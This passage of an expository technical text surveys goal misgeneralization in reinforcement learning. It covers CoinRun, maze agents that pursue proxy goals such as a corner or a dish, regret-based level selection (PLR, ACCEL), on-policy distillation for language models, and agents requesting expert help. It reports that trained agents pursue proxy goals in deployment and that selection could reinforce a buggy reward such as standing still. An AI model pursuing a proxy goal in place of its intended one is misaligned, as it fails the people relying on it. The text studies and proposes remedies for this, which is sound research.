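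The number of coins collected is a misleading measure here, because an agent that runs to the end often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the end still got it in 59.13% of 50,000 altered test levels. The earlier study allows for this by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. Later work sometimes describes 2% as enough to prevent the failure, a slightly stronger claim than the original. Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

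When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. A maze agent trained with cheese in a random spot near one corner needed more variety, and kept using location as a cue until the region of possible spots was quite large.

### Two theorems about rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain when a few such levels are enough. A level is a fixed configuration of the environment, such as a maze with particular walls, a starting square and a piece of cheese. A level separates the proxy goal from the true goal if some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than C of the true return in that level. In a non-separating level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.

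Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and separating levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average training return, pursues the proxy goal perfectly, and still falls more than βC short of the best return in deployment. To prove this, take a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-separating levels and at most 1 in separating ones, so its average loss in training is at most α.

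With α = 0.005, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, that policy loses at most 0.005 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return could end at this policy. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

Regret rules this policy out. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy π in level θ, its regret is

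$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

and the new objective is to minimize the largest regret over all available levels, $\min_\pi\max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)$. Any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best return on every distribution of those levels. A policy that observes the whole level can be optimal in each one, so the minimum is zero. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every level and, as in the bound for group DRO, on any mixture of levels. The proxy policy in the example has a regret above 0.8 in each separating level, however rare those levels are.

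The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters, as would usually be the case for a robot with a single camera. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite actions, each worth one point. Any policy then has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. So a policy with a regret of 0.5 in the cheese mazes satisfies the objective just as well as one that always gets the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this unavoidable regret to their bound and suggest refining the objective so that training continues to reduce regret in the other levels.

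### Prioritized level replay and ACCEL

Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of levels where the current policy seems to do badly, because searching every possible maze for the largest regret is impractical. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the version that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) developed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*.

1. Start with an untrained policy and an empty buffer.
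2. In each round, choose at random between a new level and a stored one.
3. On a new level, run the policy without training it and estimate its regret.
4. On a stored level, chosen mainly for high estimated regret, run the policy, train on that run and update the estimate.
5. Keep the levels with the highest estimates and repeat from step 2.

Training on the new levels pulls the policy back towards doing well on average, because those levels are random. If a share p of training uses stored levels, Jiang and colleagues bound the excess worst-case regret by 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Training only on stored levels makes the bound zero. Even then, the guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the choice of levels can improve while the other stays fixed, and training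 may never reach one.

ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds a step after each round of training on a stored level. It makes a few random edits to that level, runs the policy on the result without training, and stores the edited level if its estimated regret is high. This assumes that a small edit changes regret only slightly. Moving a wall in a maze doesn't move the cheese, so ACCEL can make many more separating mazes from one, while PLR relies on the generator for each.

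Both algorithms need an estimate of the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated this as the highest return any version of the policy had achieved on the level so far, then subtracted the current policy's average return from it. For comparison, they computed the true best return with a search algorithm, which is possible in a small maze.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They set the generator to produce between 0.001% and 10% separating levels, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training sampled levels directly from the generator. They tested every agent on separating levels.

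| Maze | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training | Result of regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, some below it |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Succeeded with exact regret, failed with ACCEL and estimated regret |

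Below these thresholds, the ordinary agents still did well in non-separating mazes and earned a high proxy return in the separating ones, so they had not simply failed to learn. ACCEL with exact regret generalized correctly in all three mazes at every share of separating levels above zero, even one in 100,000. In these tests, ACCEL's edits could not turn a non-separating level into a separating one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even if the generator produced no separating levels.

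The thresholds depend on how prominent the cue is. In the dish maze, the agent's input represented the dish six times and the cheese once. With one copy of each, all methods were fairly robust even when separating levels were rare. This dependence makes it hard to apply the 2% figure from CoinRun to other tasks.

Regret-based selection roughly doubled the training time in the first two mazes, from 40 to 80 minutes per run, because scoring levels requires extra rollouts. Longer ordinary training helped less. In the dish maze, 1.5 billion steps of it prevented the failure at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares it was less effective than most regret-based methods were after 200 million steps.

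An agent can do well on average across test mazes and still fail on some of them. The researchers tested agents on one maze with the cheese in 122 different squares. Some agents had blind spots, which were cheese positions where they failed although they handled most of the others. A regret-based method can correct a blind spot only if its search produces a level that exposes it.

### When estimated regret is wrong

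In Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key to open each chest and earns a point only for opening chests. Non-separating levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. Separating levels have ten keys and three chests, so an agent that collects all the keys wastes time. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in this environment.

Suppose the best policy would open three chests in either kind of level. In a level with ten chests, the agent once opened three by luck and now averages two, so its estimated regret is 1. In a level with three chests, it has never opened more than one and averages one, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The algorithm therefore replays the ten-chest level and drops the three-chest level, which would correct the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL suffered more than PLR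 because it had more freedom to create levels, so biased estimates could skew its training further.

Biased estimates are common outside this maze. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) scored 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task and found that the usual estimates of regret tracked the agent's success rate instead. Much of the training went to levels the agent had already mastered. Selecting levels by regret worked well when the researchers could compute it exactly.

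One proposed method scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so levels that the agent solves half the time score highest. The method outperformed PLR and ACCEL in four sets of navigation and maze tasks, and the version of PLR that trains only on stored levels was 80% slower on single-robot navigation. But a mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate near zero in many separating mazes, so the new score would rank those mazes as low as impossible ones. Nobody seems to have tested the method against proxy goals.

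*PACE* (2026) also criticises the usual estimates, because they inherit errors from the agent's predictions of return. It instead scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters.

### What regret counts that group DRO does not

Group DRO also minimizes a worst case, but over groups of stored examples. Regret is measured over complete runs of the agent, so it includes any shift that the agent causes within a level. Suppose each level is a simulated flat, and the cleaning robot gets stuck among the table legs in a study for nine steps. Its regret in that flat is high, even though nobody defined a group for table legs. Close-up views of the carpet count as often as the robot sees them.

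A level also specifies where the agent starts. In Key2Door, an agent that ignores whether it has the key would fail a level that starts it at the door without the key, so selection by regret would favour that level.

Training does not cover states that the agent cannot reach in any available level. If none of the simulated flats has a mirror, low regret does not show how the robot would react to one. It also does not show how an agent would behave in episodes longer than any in training, as in the monster game.

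Comparing the agent's return with the best possible return also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting levels by low return instead of high regret. In the corner maze, levels in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese typically made up about 80% of the buffer, and the agents did not learn to do well in either kind of level. Such a maze has the lowest possible return but zero regret, because no policy could do better. Group DRO has a similar weakness if one group consists of photographs too blurred to classify.

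*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recommends comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it, because regret doesn't measure how much harm a policy does. Suppose the best robot would add ten points of value in one flat and two in another. A robot that does nothing in the first flat has a regret of ten, and so does a robot that breaks a vase worth eight points in the second. Only the robot that breaks the vase leaves its owner worse off than having no robot.

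### Whether the levels exist and the reward is right

The guarantee assumes that the engineer can train in separating levels and that the reward is correct in them. The engineer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but something must vary the feature that the proxy depends on. If the generator always puts the cheese on the dish and no edit can separate them, selecting levels cannot help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

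To write a correct reward, someone has to decide what the goal is in unusual cases. In a maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trained to reach a yellow line. In tests with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Before adding such mazes to training, an engineer would have to decide whether shape or colour matters, because the original reward doesn't settle that.

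Selection can also magnify a mistake in the reward. If a bug rewards the agent for standing still in one level out of 10,000, it will hardly affect ordinary training. But once the agent has received that reward by chance, the level's estimated regret is high, and the selection algorithm may replay the level until the agent has learned to stand still there. In *CoinRun*, by contrast, the agent keeps learning in new levels, where the coin is elsewhere, without receiving any reward information from them. The paper reports that the agent generalized correctly.

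Adding separating levels late in training may be less effective than including them from the start. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one kind of object and then another, for three million steps each. When the agents later chose between pairs of objects, they still favoured the colours and shapes of the first goal, even when the second goal shared neither. This evidence is indirect because the second stage, unlike a separating level, never penalised the agents for pursuing the first goal.

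### On-policy distillation

A language model can generate its own training situations by writing. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, conventionally on a fixed collection of texts. On-policy distillation uses the student's own answers, much as DAgger uses the states that a clone reaches. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, and the student trains to match them:

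$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position t, and D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that training on fixed texts can fail even when its loss is zero. The proof concerns models that start from a fully masked text and fill in many positions at once. Suppose half the training texts consist entirely of a's and the other half entirely of b's. When every position is masked, the correct probability of an a at each one is 50%. Once one letter is visible, all the others must match it. A student that has learned these probabilities exactly has zero loss. But if it fills ten masked positions independently in its first step, the letters all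 match only about 0.2% of the time. Otherwise, the student has to continue from a mixture of a's and b's, which never occurred in training.

On-policy distillation takes more computation because the student must keep writing new answers and the teacher must process each of them. It also relies on the teacher's predictions being good for text the teacher would not have written. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems by having the teacher take over partway through a student's answer. When the student's answer was wrong, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the student's part grew longer. To address this, the paper trains on the whole answer if it is correct and only on an opening portion if it is wrong.

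*Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) lets the teacher write a continuation from selected points, which generally makes its predictions more certain. But each token the teacher adds moves the text further from what the student would write, so the continuations must be short.

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher tested was the least effective for a student with 1.7 billion parameters. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its token-by-token signal distinguished the student's correct answers from incorrect ones.

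The training loss can't reveal a fault that the teacher shares. If the teacher favours long answers, a student that learns to do the same will have a lower loss. Some of the student's own faults can also persist. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and sometimes stop before giving a final answer. Five on-policy variants failed to fix the early stopping. On two sets of chart questions outside the training distribution, the method changed the student's accuracy by only 2 to 5 points.

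### Asking for help

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that if no level available before deployment separates the goals, the agent may have to ask an expert when it meets an unfamiliar situation. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a benchmark. An agent masters a set of training tasks alone and then faces different tasks with an expert available. At every step, a separate policy decides which of the two acts.

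Each step the expert takes reduces the reward by a chosen fraction of the expert's average reward per step. If the fraction is 1, leaving every step to the expert gives a total reward of about zero. The expert is unavailable during training, so the researchers use a simulation to choose between strategies. In the simulation, the trained agent stands in for the expert, and a weaker agent trained on fewer tasks stands in for the novice. Setting this up requires a rough idea of how badly the real agent will do on the new tasks.

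Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a near-optimal strategy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. Help from the expert also causes distribution shift, because the expert may hand back control in a state that the agent would never have reached alone. The relay experiments with simulated robots show that such handovers can go badly.

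Expert help can also provide training data. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving agent hands over control when the danger it predicts exceeds a threshold. The expert drives for a short time, and the agent trains on the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates are better than its own. This takes less of the expert's time than labelling every state, as DAgger does, but it depends on the agent recognising dangerous states.

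*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) trains a separate helper on stored data to decide when to call for an intervention. In one example, an agent looking for a stuffed toy kept searching the same room, and two interventions were enough for it to finish the task. Here too, the agent may reach states that are missing from the helper's data.

An agent pursuing a proxy goal may not trigger a request for help. The CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So a rule that requests help when predicted reward is low would not stop the agent from running past the coin to the wall.
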